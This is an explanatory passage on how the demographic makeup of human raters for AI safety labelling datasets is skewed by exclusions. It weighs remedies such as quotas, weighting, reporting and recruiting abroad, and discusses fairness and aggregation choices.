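In the DICES project, which was designed around diversity, removing raters for poor work changed the demographic mix. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 62 women and 61 men, then removed 19 raters for problems such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This left 57 women and 47 men, a loss of 8% of the women and 23% of the men. The filter also removed 6 of the 29 Black raters, 5 of the 30 white raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. The difference between men and women is unlikely to be chance, but the ethnic groups are too small to support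 much of a conclusion.

The men who were removed may well have been careless. But Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected their answers before deciding whether to remove them. Because the project was about honest disagreement, this test could flag the people whose views the researchers wanted to record.

Removing workers who fail an attention check can have little effect on an average. Suppose a sample of 1,000 matches the population, with 330 graduates, and the check removes 10% of the graduates and 20% of everyone else. Graduates then make up 36% of the remaining sample instead of 33%, and the share who call the reply harmful falls from 53.4% to 52.9%. The loss is more serious for small groups. A study with 20 older Hispanic participants would have too few left if it lost five of them.

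Researchers can reweight the sample after exclusions, but this assumes that the excluded people would have answered like similar people who were kept. They can also report the main result with and without the excluded people, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the exclusions.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies solve different problems, and most studies need more than one.

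Quotas set a target number of people for each group. They work better than weighting for groups that would otherwise be almost absent, because they add real people instead of counting one person 22 times. But some quotas are hard to fill. Weidinger and colleagues couldn't find enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. Quotas also recruit only group members who use the platform, and Pauketat and colleagues' results suggest that these people's views can be unusual even when their age, sex and ethnicity match the census.

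Researchers need equal numbers from each group to compare groups, but proportional numbers to estimate a national average. Pew does both by recruiting extra Asian Americans, so that it can report on them separately, and then weighting their responses down to their share of the population. Any project with a fixed target population can do the same if it knows its raters' demographics.

Keeping each person's label, instead of only the majority's, lets others apply different weights later. It also shows how divided raters were about a conversation, for example 60 to 40. However, it puts raters' privacy at greater risk.

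Collecting enough labels to compare groups is expensive. In DICES, a rater typically took two minutes per conversation. Having 104 people rate 350 conversations therefore takes about 1,210 hours and costs roughly $18,200 at $15 an hour before fees. Five raters per conversation would cost $875. Maurer and colleagues suggest collecting more labels only where groups are likely to disagree. Slurs against women, for example, need ratings from many women of different backgrounds, while uncontroversial texts may need only a few raters.

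Reporting who the raters were costs almost nothing. Sap and colleagues found that raters' beliefs predicted their ratings better than race did, so they recommend publishing raters' attitudes as well as their demographics. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a format with a field for raters' demographics, so software could search for datasets by who labelled them. Reporting doesn't correct a skew, but other researchers need the information to know that a correction is necessary.

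Recruiting abroad is the only one of these remedies that helps when a system's users live in many countries, since weighting a sample of Americans can't show what Indians find offensive. It is unsuitable for a survey of US opinion. Researchers who recruit abroad also have to make decisions about languages, translation and pay, and a handful of participants can't represent a whole country. PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country.

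### Accuracy, fairness and majority opinion

One reason to want a representative group of raters is accuracy, which can only be judged against a specific population. For a survey of Americans, that is the US public. For a chatbot, it might be the people who use it, everyone its answers affect, or the citizens of the countries where it operates, and each choice weights the raters differently.

The other reason is fairness. People who have to live with a system's decisions have a claim to a say in them, even if including them would barely change the average. Proportional representation may not satisfy that claim. Suppose the STAR rates for hate speech apply to attacks on Black people, so that 50% of Black raters and 41% of others would say the chatbot broke the rule. About 41.8% of raters would say so in a pool that is 9% Black, like Anthropic's general workers in 2022, and 42.3% in a pool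 that is 14% Black, like the US population. If only Black raters judged these conversations, 50% would say so.

Weidinger and colleagues defend this kind of matching by arguing that experience of discrimination is a form of expertise and that the affected group's judgement is more legitimate. The argument is strong for questions such as whether a remark is insulting, which depend partly on how its targets understand it. But members of the targeted groups found no violation in half of their ratings, so there is no single group view to defer to. Matching also gives the most abusive material to the people it attacks, which makes warnings, breaks and the right to skip a conversation more important. The STAR team included rest and opt-out steps, and paid for time so that nobody had a reason to rush.

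Even a correct average of opinions can be morally wrong. A representative sample of Americans includes people with racist beliefs, who in Sap and colleagues' study saw less racism in anti-Black posts. Including them in proportion would make the labels a more accurate record of public opinion, but might make the resulting filter less effective. Some questions also have answers that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a medical claim is false. In 30% of the DICES conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" while most of the crowd chose "safe", and the reverse happened in 4%. The expert label probably deserves more weight in disputes about misinformation, but it is much less obvious why the view of a few in-house experts should outweigh that of 104 people in disputes about political bias.

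The objection applies equally to the alternatives. If a company doesn't consult the public, its own staff will make the same moral judgements, and they are an even smaller and less representative group. Public input can reveal disagreements the staff had missed and give the rules some legitimacy, though it doesn't prove them right. Limits that no majority can override are a useful safeguard. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their policies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. But it rated most pairs of rights and policy clauses as neutral, so the test was not demanding.

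Even with a perfect sample, researchers must decide how to combine the answers. Suppose 70% of the public belongs to a majority group and 30% to a minority. One rule is supported by 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and a second by 60% of both. Averaging favours the first, more divisive rule by 65% to 60%. Konya and colleagues instead ranked responses by their support in the least supportive group, which would favour the second rule. Choosing between these methods is a moral decision about how much protection a minority should have.
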